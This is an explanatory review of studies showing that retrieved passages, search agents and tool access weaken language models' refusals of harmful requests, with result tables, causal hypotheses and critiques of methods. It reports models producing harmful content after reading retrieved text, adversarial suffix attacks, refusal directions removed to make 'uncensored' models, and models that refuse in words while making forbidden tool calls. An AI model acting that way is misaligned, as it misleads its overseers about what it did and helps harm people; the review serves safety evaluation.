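The table gives the unsafe response rate, the share of answers that the classifier labelled unsafe. The middle columns split the second setting by whether any of the five passages contained a harmful answer to the question. The last column combines these two groups, using the researchers' finding that 94.7% of the sets of passages were safe.

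| Model | No retrieval | Safe passages | Unsafe passages | All passages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
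| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers rose from about 17 to more than 500, and spread from 7 of the 16 categories to all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave very few unsafe answers with or without retrieval. Zephyr hardly changed because its developers had already removed much of its safety training, so retrieval had little to weaken. Gemma also appears unaffected, but for a different reason explained below.

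Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the passages made almost no difference to the rates.

### Most unsafe answers followed safe passages

An obvious explanation is that Wikipedia supplied the harmful information. To check this, the researchers had two models look for harmful answers in the passages, counted a passage as unsafe only if both agreed, and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer, mostly to questions about malware. For Llama 3 8B, the total unsafe rate is

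0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About 82% of unsafe answers (7.5 of every 9.2) therefore followed safe passages. If an operator could replace every unsafe set of passages with a safe one, and the model behaved as it did with the other safe sets, the rate of unsafe answers would fall only to 7.9%. That is still more than 20 times the rate without retrieval.

The choice of questions can't explain the rise from 0.3% to 7.9%. Questions with safe passages made up nearly the whole collection, so the model's rate on them without retrieval can't have been much above 0.3%. The gap between 7.9% and 31.5% is harder to interpret, because malware was already one of Llama 3 8B's weakest categories. The model might have answered some of those questions more readily whatever the passages contained.

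An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when provided with safe passages. Sometimes the model had used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned a passage on why people deny climate change, and how to respond to them, into a misleading speech. Other times the model added harmful details it had learned in training, even though it was told to use only the documents. Later researchers have run controlled tests to separate the possible causes.

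### Safer models, more passages and poor readers

Models that were safer without retrieval were mostly safer with it too. But testing models only without retrieval can miss large differences between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B both gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval, but with retrieved passages Llama's rate was about nine times as high as Claude's.

A single passage was enough to change a model's behaviour considerably, and adding more tended to make it worse, even though nearly all the passages were safe.

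Gemma's low rate seems to come from its difficulty finding answers in the passages. An and colleagues gave each model 445 harmless questions with the right answer somewhere in the passages. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and declined to answer 22.2%, often because it failed to identify anything relevant in them. The other ten models answered 64 to 78% correctly and declined less than 5%. A model that can't find the answer to a harmless question will also fail to answer many harmful ones, and a better version might lose this protection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, so a model can be good at finding answers in passages and still refuse harmful questions.

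Retrieval can make a model more vulnerable to plain harmful requests but less vulnerable to attacks designed for prompts without retrieved passages. Some automated attacks add a string of text to a harmful request and adjust the string until the model complies. Strings developed against Llama 3 8B without retrieval mostly failed once the prompt contained retrieved passages. Strings developed with the passages in place worked better, although adding a string to the question also changes which passages the retriever finds.

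### Refusals by search agents

An and colleagues used a fixed pipeline and a fairly clean collection. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) instead tested search agents based on GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they built one agent that searches Wikipedia and two that search the web, using the software frameworks Agno and AutoGen.

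Two of their test sets, 200 prompts from XSTest and 250 tasks from SafeArena, contain harmful requests. The other two, adapted from BBQ and AIR-Bench 2024, contain questions that invite stereotyped or discriminatory answers. The researchers also tried giving the agent two safety instructions: to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a search query, and to check its answer for accuracy and ethical problems.

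The table shows refusal rates averaged over the five models and, where relevant, the three agents. The averages are calculated from the published rates.

| Test set | No retrieval | Agents | Agents with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 97% | 80% | 86% |
| SafeArena (harmful tasks) | 84% | 61% | 73% |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 90% | 66% | 80% |
| AIR-Bench (discrimination) | 75% | 52% | 60% |

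On average, the safety instructions recovered between a third and three fifths of the lost refusals, but the effect varied widely. With the instructions, Llama 3.2 3B's AutoGen agent refused 82% of the SafeArena tasks, up from 61% and the same as without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent did worse on XSTest with the instructions, dropping from 85% to 76%. An operator can easily add such instructions but can't assume that they help.

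When a model answers a request it would have refused without retrieval, the answer is not always harmful. Yu and colleagues also had a judge model score responses from 1 (clearly harmful) to 5 (safe and considerate). On XSTest, Llama's refusal rate fell from 98% to 86% with the Wikipedia agent, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81. Scores fell further on SafeArena, where GPT-4o-mini's went from 4.59 without retrieval to between 4.00 and 4.10 with it.

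The presence of retrieved text seemed to matter more than its amount or accuracy. With Llama, retrieving one document caused most of the drop in refusals. Letting the agent search four times and retrieve ten documents each time lowered refusals only slightly more. An and colleagues saw a larger effect when they added passages. Better search queries did not make the agent less safe.

Retrieval weakens refusals less in larger models. With the Wikipedia agent, Gemma 3 1B refused 24% of the SafeArena tasks, down from 82% without retrieval. Gemma 3 27B refused 70%, down from 91%, and lost only 6 points on XSTest. A gap remains at every size, as Yu and colleagues stress, but on SafeArena it was less than half as large for the 27B model as for the 1B model, which would matter to a developer choosing between them.

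*SafeSearch* (2025) also reports that search agents gave more harmful answers than the same models without search, especially after training that rewarded only usefulness. In *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), agents that search at length and write reports refused far less often than the underlying models did alone.

### Are these agents less safe than models without safety training?

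According to the summary of the paper by Yu and colleagues, agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without retrieval. The uncensored models are versions whose internal direction associated with refusing has been removed, much as the "source direction" was removed in the authority experiments.

Each cell in the table below gives the refusal rate of the uncensored model, followed by the lowest rate among the three agents without safety instructions. Bold marks the cases where the agent refused less often. GPT-4o-mini is missing because it has no uncensored version.

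| Model | BBQ | AIR-Bench | XSTest | SafeArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13% / 58% | 16% / 43% | 6% / 55% | 10% / 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | **74% / 45%** | **47% / 39%** | 79% / 86% | 58% / 61% |
| Gemma 3 4B | **75% / 46%** | 37% / 58% | 75% / 78% | 24% / 57% |
| Mistral 7B | **93% / 78%** | **47% / 42%** | 47% / 78% | 46% / 47% |

The claim holds in five of the eight comparisons on bias questions and in none of the eight on harmful requests. It fails in every comparison for Qwen, which matters because uncensoring removed Qwen's refusals most thoroughly. Uncensored Mistral still refused 93% of the BBQ questions, against 95% for the ordinary version, so an agent can refuse less often than uncensored Mistral without having lost all its safety training.

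A supplementary experiment partly supports the claim for harmful requests. A Llama agent with a dense retriever refused 68% of XSTest prompts and 36% of SafeArena tasks, compared with 78% and 54% for the uncensored model. But the agent's answers on XSTest scored as slightly safer on average (4.59 against 4.41), and the two were nearly equal on SafeArena. Retrieval clearly weakened refusals in these small models, but for harmful requests it usually did less damage than deliberately removing refusals.

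### Questions that are harmless in context

The agents' bias scores fell sharply. On BBQ, a score of 5 means that a response avoids or thoughtfully explains stereotypes, and 1 means that it repeats them uncritically. Gemma's score dropped from 4.83 to 2.22 with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini's from 4.28 to 3.13 with one of the web agents.

However, Yu and colleagues replaced the original BBQ questions, which describe invented situations that no search could find, with general ones, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. In many countries, employment statistics answer that question, and a search agent is meant to look up such answers. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent reported that most victims of domestic violence are women, an answer they describe as statistically supported but potentially reinforcing a stereotype. Some of the measured loss of safety may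 therefore be accurate answers to reasonable questions, so the results on XSTest and SafeArena are better evidence about refusals.

An and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Their categories include unauthorised legal practice, but an assistant that retrieves from a store of statutes is meant to answer legal questions. The same applies to medical advice in a hospital. An operator who copied their definitions could count the assistant's ordinary answers as safety failures.

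### Refusing on principle and failing to find an answer

A model can decline a harmful request because the request is harmful or because the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Most tests count both as safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separate the two and give an example in which Phi-4 received a request related to a violent crime. Without passages, the model objected that the topic was harmful. With random passages about gardening, it apologised that the documents didn't cover the subject. The second reply doesn't show that the model would still decline if someone added a relevant document.

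In their tests, models refused for lack of information more often as the passages became less relevant. The instruction to answer only from the documents encourages such refusals, and An and colleagues used the same kind of instruction. Some of the answers they counted as safe may therefore have been refusals because the documents lacked the information, rather than because the request was harmful. If so, Llama 3 8B's 9.2% rate of unsafe answers understates how much retrieval weakened its willingness to refuse harmful requests.

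Sorting refusals by reason is error-prone. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do it and compared 100 of its labels with those of two people. Its labels matched one person's 84% of the time and the other's 85%, while the two people agreed with each other 92% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the people thought the response wasn't a refusal. A typical response of this kind began with an apology for having no suitable documents and then answered the question from general knowledge.

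### When safety judges disagree

The same researchers ran three safety classifiers on all 6,920 responses and measured how well each pair agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

The overall rates look similar, because the classifiers flagged 14 to 20% of the responses. The differences are much larger within categories.

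| Category | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

A bank that tested its assistant with ShieldGemma alone might conclude that the assistant almost never helped with fraud. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three classifiers and counted a response as unsafe if at least two flagged it. All three showed broadly the same changes between settings, so comparisons between settings are more reliable than absolute rates.

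The classifier used by An and colleagues disagreed with a second one on 15% of answers, which is more than the rise in flagged answers when Llama 3 8B used retrieval. Random mistakes can't explain that rise, though, because the same classifier flagged just 0.3% of the model's answers without retrieval. It may have been more likely to wrongly flag a long answer about a dangerous subject than a one-line refusal, and the comparison of the two classifiers doesn't rule this out.

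### Newer tests of retrieval

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested agents that open a web page chosen by the user. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real pages and told eight open models to answer based on the page. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one.

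These rates are much higher than those An and colleagues found, partly because the two tests use different thresholds. A score of 3 covers answers that engage with the request but contain nothing glaringly inappropriate, which Llama Guard 2 might well have labelled safe. The researchers also searched for pages that would help with the request, although they kept relevant pages of every kind, including warnings. Human checks and a second judge mostly supported the scores. However, 47% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs in this setting consisted only of another attempt to use a tool, so its score is weak evidence of what it would have told the user.

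The researchers also tested six models from leading companies, using pages that argued against the harmful request. Without a page, Claude Sonnet (average score 1.00) and o4-mini (1.08) refused almost everything, and GPT-4 (1.37) came close. Adding a page raised these three scores by only 0.07 to 0.09, but the effect varied widely between companies. The increase was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with an average of 0.45 for the open models. The increases might have been larger with pages that supported the request.

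An agent can also refuse before it retrieves anything, but many do not. When Nawal and colleagues gave eleven models harmful requests and let them decide whether to search, six models searched in response to at least 26.7% of the requests.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Searching is one kind of tool use, and tests of other tools show that refusals can depend heavily on whether a model is shown tools and told to use them. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful tasks with and without tools. Telling a model that it was an agent had little consistent effect. Showing it the tools but telling it to reply only in words lowered refusals by 8.5 to 54.5 points. Telling it to use the tools lowered refusals by 15.5 to 84.4 points compared with ordinary conversation.

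| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, reply in words | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 83% | 79% |

Gemma 4 and gpt-oss are much more recent than the models in the earlier retrieval studies, yet they also became less likely to refuse. But the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the figures may not apply to products that reason before acting. The tasks also involved harmful actions as well as information, whereas reading a web page does not itself harm anyone. These drops are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of search alone.

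Some models refuse a request in their reply but carry it out with a tool. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), five models refused 44 to 76% of harmful requests in chat. Given the refused requests again with tools available, the models made an unsafe tool call in 11 to 54% of cases. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found models refusing and making a forbidden tool call in the same response. With prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden tool call alongside 211 of those refusals (79%). Prompts that stressed safety reduced the problem, to 1% of refusals for Claude, but did not eliminate it across the six models.

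A test based only on the final answer would count all of these as refusals. For a search agent, the equivalent check is to record its search queries as well as what it writes.

### What the latest system cards test

AI companies publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers harmful requests in single questions and longer conversations, and malicious use of coding and computer-use agents. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it handled such requests better with the safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat product. It refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent models.

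Other results from the same year suggest that refusals have become more reliable in some areas. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly at a high rate to single harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

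None of these figures compares responses to the same harmful requests with and without retrieved documents. The contents of the September card list tests of search ability and of resistance to instructions hidden in web pages, but no such comparison. A good score with a coding tool is encouraging because it shows that safety training can reach beyond plain conversation, but it doesn't measure how a model responds after reading five relevant passages. An almost perfect score without those passages can be misleading, as it was for Llama 3 8B.

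The older experiments are therefore mainly a reason to test current models. Studies of models from 2024 to 2026 have also found that retrieval weakens refusals, but the size of the effect ranges from under one point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to tens of points for small open models. The 9.2% figure is not a sound estimate for a current commercial assistant. Such assistants also have classifiers outside the model that can block an answer when the model fails to refuse.

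Outsiders cannot easily produce a better estimate. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their benchmark because sending them hundreds of harmful questions would break the companies' terms of service and could get the researchers banned. They asked people with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

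## Why safety training does not fully carry over to retrieval

About four fifths of the unsafe answers Llama 3 8B gave with retrieval came after passages that contained no harmful answer, so removing harmful answers from the documents would not have prevented them. Researchers have offered at least five explanations for how retrieval weakens refusals. More than one could be true, but each leads to a different prediction.

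| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The passages supply the harmful content | Harm rises only when the passages contain the answer |
| A long prompt weakens refusals | Any long text raises harm, even text about gardening |
| On-topic text activates harmful knowledge the model already has | Harm rises with passages on the subject that lack the answer, and the harmful details come from the model |
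| Answering from documents differs from the tasks in safety training | Telling the model to answer from documents raises harm, even if the text in the prompt stays the same |
| Having searched commits the model to answering | A page does less harm if the model opened it before receiving the harmful request |

### Documents with and without the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed RAG-Safety-Bench to separate the effects of content, topic and length. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles and write harmful questions that the articles answer. The version they tested has 346 questions on 20 kinds of harm, from fraud to chemical weapons.

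The researchers tested five open models on every question under four conditions: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same subject that lack the answer, and with random articles on harmless subjects. For a question about making a bomb, the on-topic articles included one on blast walls, and the random ones included one on climate change and birds. The researchers put the articles straight into the prompt, so a model could not appear safe just because a retriever failed to find the right article. In a check using GPT-4.1-mini, the articles chosen to contain the answer fully answered 58% of the questions and partly answered the rest, while the on-topic articles answered none.

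All five models gave harmful answers most often with the answer-bearing article and least often with random articles. With on-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as they were without documents, or less so. Phi was slightly more harmful, and Qwen was clearly more harmful.

The researchers also measured accuracy, which is the share of answers that gave the specific information requested.

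| Model | No documents | Answer-bearing | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The rates of harm were lower than these figures. Some accurate answers described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and the safety classifiers did not flag them. In others, the model gave the information but said it was for educational purposes only.

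An answer can also be harmful without being accurate. On-topic articles clearly raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers, but its accuracy rose by less than 2 points, so most of the additional harmful answers probably lacked the specific fact requested. In one case, when asked about dispersing a chemical agent, Qwen said that the on-topic documents didn't contain the details, then listed practical considerations of its own. With random documents, it said only that they didn't cover the question.

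RAG-Safety-Bench provides good evidence that passages can supply harmful content, but its evidence on prompt length is weaker than it looks. In all three conditions with documents, the model was instructed to answer only from those documents, so it could have refused for lack of information even if it had become less willing to refuse for safety reasons. The random articles were also sometimes short, totaling about 8,000 characters in one published example, compared with 34,000 for the on-topic articles.

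A better argument against length is that the answer-bearing condition did more harm than the on-topic condition, even though it used less text. The answer-bearing condition used a single article of at most about 12,000 characters, whereas the on-topic condition nearly always used three articles, so length can't be the main cause.

The weak effect of on-topic articles seems to conflict with An and colleagues' finding that safe passages made most models more harmful. The choice of questions may explain the difference. The questions in RAG-Safety-Bench are about particular facts from an article, and exclude requests to write harmful content or give specialised advice. An and colleagues' questions cover misinformation, political campaigning and financial advice. A model can turn almost any document about climate change into a misleading speech, but it can't reveal an obscure fact that it never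 learned. If on-topic text works by activating a model's own knowledge, it should have little effect on answers about such facts.

### Relevant pages and irrelevant ones

Nawal and colleagues found that topic had a much stronger effect in AgentReveal, their experiments with agents that open a given web page. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 to 5 for relevance to the harmful request and for stance, where 1 meant opposing the harmful act and 5 meant directly enabling it. Human ratings of 300 pages mostly agreed with GPT-4's. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers across eight open models, from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

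| What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Irrelevant page | 1.72 |
| Relevant page that opposes the harmful act | 2.25 |
| Relevant page with a neutral stance | 2.71 |
| Relevant page that directly enables the act | 2.91 |
| All relevant pages | 2.66 |

In all eight models, relevant pages led to more harmful answers than either irrelevant pages or no page. The irrelevant pages covered dangerous topics (malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux), and some gave instructions. Dangerous text therefore did not weaken refusals when it was unrelated to the request. However, the test with irrelevant pages reused only 15 pages, while the relevant set has 1,405.

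The prompt asked the model to carry out the harmful request "based on the content" of the page, so a model given an irrelevant page could again decline for lack of information. In a supplementary experiment that avoids this problem, six of the models first opened a Wikipedia article about bicycles in response to a harmless message, then received the harmful request with no instruction to use the article. Their mean harmfulness score was 1.74, compared with 1.80 without a page (both calculated from the published scores). Using a tool and having retrieved text in the prompt were not enough to weaken refusals.

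One article about bicycles can't rule out an effect in much longer prompts. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite several studies in which models answered harmful questions more readily in long contexts.

### Pages that argue against the request

The researchers call the rise from 1.80 to 2.25 with opposing pages the "Safe Source Paradox". In one example, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it received the request alone. It wrote one after opening a page that told fire wardens how to respond to bomb threats but contained nothing about how to write them.

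The average rose in seven of the eight models, and in five the rise was statistically clear. The paper describes it as a 25% increase, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. Some of the rise may also come from fairly mild answers, since a model that summarises a safety page instead of refusing could score 2 or 3 without giving any dangerous help.

Differences between the pages are a more serious problem. Besides their stance, opposing and enabling pages may differ in length, vocabulary and the authority of the site. The human raters also noticed that some opposing pages warned against an act while still describing how to do it, and a safety classifier flagged 19% of the opposing pages as unsafe. Part of the harm may therefore have come from the passages themselves.

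The far smaller increases for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also came from opposing pages. Those averages exclude requests for copyrighted text because pages opposing copyright violations usually discuss enforcement rather than the requested work.

### Where the harmful details come from

If on-topic text activates knowledge the model already has, the harmful details should come from the model and not from the page. Nawal and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with 100 requests each. The opposing page made the answer more harmful for 26 requests with the 7B model and 28 with the 14B model. In those cases, the pages scored about 2 on the harmfulness scale, while the answers scored more than 4. Around 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page.

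An answer can paraphrase a page without repeating its wording, so the researchers also compared the answers with what each model wrote for the same request when it had no page and its tendency to refuse had been switched off. Measured by shared vocabulary, 79% of the smaller model's 14 answers and 91% of the larger model's 11 were closer to this text than to the page. These samples are small, and some resemblance is expected because two answers to one request by the same model will usually share more words than an answer and a safety page.

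The researchers also compared requests that each model could fulfil from memory with requests that it could not. When Qwen2.5-14B was given an opposing page, its answers had an average harmfulness score of 4.15 for the requests it could fulfil and 2.25 for the others. The link between the model's knowledge and the harmfulness of its answers remained after the researchers adjusted for how harmful its answers were without a page. For the 7B model, the link was weak after this adjustment.

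One result for the 7B model fits the activation explanation less well. The opposing page raised harm for 35% of the requests that the model couldn't fulfil from memory, but only 16% of those it could. The researchers offer a plausible explanation, which is that the model already gave harmful answers to many of the requests it could fulfil, leaving less room for an increase. Even so, prior knowledge alone doesn't predict when a page will raise harm.

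In the most informative test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous terms in the opposing pages with neutral placeholders but kept the warnings and sentence structure. The researchers then measured the probability that the tested model's answer would begin with a word typical of refusals.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page | 18% | 30% |
| Opposing page with dangerous terms replaced | 65% | 81% |
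| Unrelated page | 77% | 79% |

Replacing the terms restored about 72% of the lost probability in the smaller model and 82% in the larger one. The warnings on the page evidently did not weaken the refusals.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect for a typical request, because the researchers say they chose 50 requests per model for which the opposing page had raised harm. They also don't make clear how they found 50, since they count only 26 and 28 elsewhere in the paper. Their list of refusal words includes "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", which could just as well begin an answer saying that the page doesn't cover the subject. Replacing the dangerous terms may therefore have led the model to refuse the request as harmful again, or it may only have made the page useless for answering it.

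### Opening the page before or after the request

In the main experiments, a single message gave the page's address and made the harmful request. The model therefore read the request before opening the page, and this order might have committed it to answering. To test this, Nawal and colleagues first asked the model only to open the page, then made the harmful request in a second message.

Opening the page in an earlier turn lowered mean harmfulness from 2.66 to 2.44 and made seven of the eight models less harmful. Both versions used the same pages, so differences between pages can't explain the result. Among the four Qwen models, the reduction shrank with model size, from 0.41 for the smallest to 0.21 for the largest. Even when the page was opened in an earlier turn, every model's average harmfulness was higher than without a page, so commitment could explain only part of the increase.

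The researchers checked whether the second message simply gave the model another chance to refuse. In six models, using pages that directly enabled the harmful act, opening the page earlier lowered average harm by 0.29, while putting a harmless greeting before the original single message lowered it by only 0.10. Inserting an unrelated question, such as what the capital of Australia is, between opening the page and making the request lowered harm by a further 0.11, and another by just 0.02, so the page did not gradually lose its influence.

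These checks leave another possible cause, the order of the text. The model reads the request before the page when there is one message, and after the page when there are two. The researchers also pasted the page into the prompt ahead of the request, without any tool, and the average was 2.47, almost the same as with two messages. A model may be more likely to refuse a harmful request if it reads the request last.

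A test with harmless trivia questions also fits this explanation. Seven models answered 68.5% of the questions correctly when the page came after the question and 85.0% when it came before. To separate the effect of commitment from the effect of order, researchers could let the model open the page after reading the request, then repeat the request after the page.

Results for commercial models varied. Opening the page earlier lowered the average by 0.04 for o4-mini, 0.07 for GPT-4 and 0.26 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last a slightly larger drop than for the average open model. For DeepSeek-V3, it raised the average by 0.37, so any explanation based on commitment or order has at least one large exception.

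### Does the retrieved content matter?

Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". The group that ran the experiments on relevance varied different things, so its results do not necessarily contradict this conclusion.

Yu and colleagues based the claim on their test of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in which extra documents and better search queries made little difference to refusals. The better queries raised the share of correct documents the model found from 17% to 50%, but the researchers measured this on factual claims unrelated to the harmful requests. The increase therefore doesn't show that the documents retrieved for those requests became more relevant.

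The agent presumably always searched for the subject of the request, and the researchers never replaced the results with documents about something else. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that once an agent has retrieved one document about a harmful request, more documents or more accurate ones make little difference. AgentReveal tested the broader claim directly with irrelevant pages, and RAG-Safety-Bench did so with random articles. Both found results that contradict it.

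Yu and colleagues may still be right that the task matters as well as the text. They hypothesise that retrieved content leads a model to treat its task as summarising information rather than judging whether a request is safe, and that an agent's instructions to search and answer may override its safety instructions.

Some evidence suggests that a change of task can weaken refusals before a model retrieves anything. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused less often when the prompt merely listed tools and told them to reply in words. But those requests involved harmful actions, and the models in AgentReveal did not become more harmful when they used a tool to open an irrelevant page. Tools may therefore weaken refusals most when they could help carry out the request.

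No experiment here isolates the effect of the instruction to answer from documents. A clean test would put the same relevant page in two prompts, one with an instruction to answer from the page and one with the page as background and no instruction to use it. If the first prompt led to more harm, the task of answering from documents would be part of the cause.

### How RLHF could produce this failure

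In a 2023 paper, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described two reasons safety training fails, both of which could apply to retrieval. The first, mismatched generalisation, occurs when a model's abilities carry over to a new kind of prompt but its safety training doesn't. For example, a model might summarise documents well but fail to refuse when a harmful request comes with documents. The second, competing objectives, occurs when a model is trained both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt makes these goals conflict.

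RLHF could cause mismatched generalisation because it averages the reward over the training prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 combines a harmful request with retrieved documents, and answering it scores 5 points less than refusing. A model that answered every such prompt would lose only 0.0005 points per prompt on average. Training would do little to correct this behaviour unless what the model learned from other harmful requests carried over.

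The RLHF objective also gives a way to describe competing objectives. If training reached the best possible balance between the reward r and the penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref, the trained model π would satisfy

ln[π(refuse) / π(answer)] = ln[π_ref(refuse) / π_ref(answer)] + [r(refuse) − r(answer)] / β

The left side is the log-odds of refusing when the only two options are "refuse" and "answer". The first term on the right is the starting model's tendency to refuse rather than answer. The second is the reward model's score for refusing minus its score for answering, divided by β, the weight of the penalty.

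Suppose that for a harmful request without documents, these terms are −1 and 6, so the log-odds are 5 and the model refuses 99.3% of the time. Relevant documents might make the starting model more likely to answer, changing the first term to −3. The reward model might also score an answer as more helpful, reducing the second term to 4. The log-odds then fall to 1, and the model refuses only 73% of the time. These numbers are invented. Real training also doesn't reach the exact optimum, especially on prompts unlike those in the training set.

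An and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They suspect that relevant documents make a request seem safe, so the model prioritizes helpfulness, and that when it answers, it adds information from its training to be as helpful as possible. They also note that combining information from documents differs from the tasks used in safety training.

This competition between helpfulness and refusal fits the results on relevance better than an unfamiliar format alone does. Irrelevant pages did not raise harm, even though they put the prompt in much the same format as relevant ones. The competition would explain this, since an irrelevant page contains little the model could use to help. But the comparison isn't decisive, because a model that replies that the page doesn't cover the subject could be hiding the effect of an unfamiliar format.

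The link to RLHF is still a conjecture, because the experiments only measure how models behave with different documents. They don't measure either term in the formula or compare models whose safety training included retrieval with models whose safety training didn't. The failure is probably not specific to RLHF, since the models in AgentReveal had gone through various combinations of imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning.

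### What happens inside the model

The closest evidence from models' internal states is about tool use rather than retrieval. *Behavior Beyond Text* measures a "refusal signal" in five open models. To calculate it, the researchers took the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests, then measured how far the state for a new prompt pointed in that direction.

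In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when a harmful request came with tools. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call. In a random pair of one unsafe and one safe case, the unsafe case had the weaker signal 76 to 86% of the time.

The researchers then restored the signal to the strength it has when the model has no tools. This prevented only 13 to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, but 90% in Gemma 3 27B. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call rather than a safer one, so the signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. The signal is also an imperfect measure of refusal, because removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often.

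These experiments both added tools and reworded the requests, so they can't show which change weakened the signal. They also involved no retrieved documents. Relevant passages might weaken the same signal, but that hasn't been tested.

Anyone who runs that test will need to distinguish refusals on safety grounds from refusals because the model can't find the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question was unanswerable, one was unsafe, and the other two were harmless versions that the model should answer.

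In the six models studied, safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge corresponded to similar internal directions. The similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the models' later layers.

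A strong refusal signal after a model reads random documents could therefore just mean that the documents lack the answer. The overlap might also help explain why random documents gave the safest results. Finding no answer could trigger some of the same internal activity as a safety refusal and make the model less likely to answer from its own knowledge. Son and colleagues did not test this, because none of their prompts included documents.

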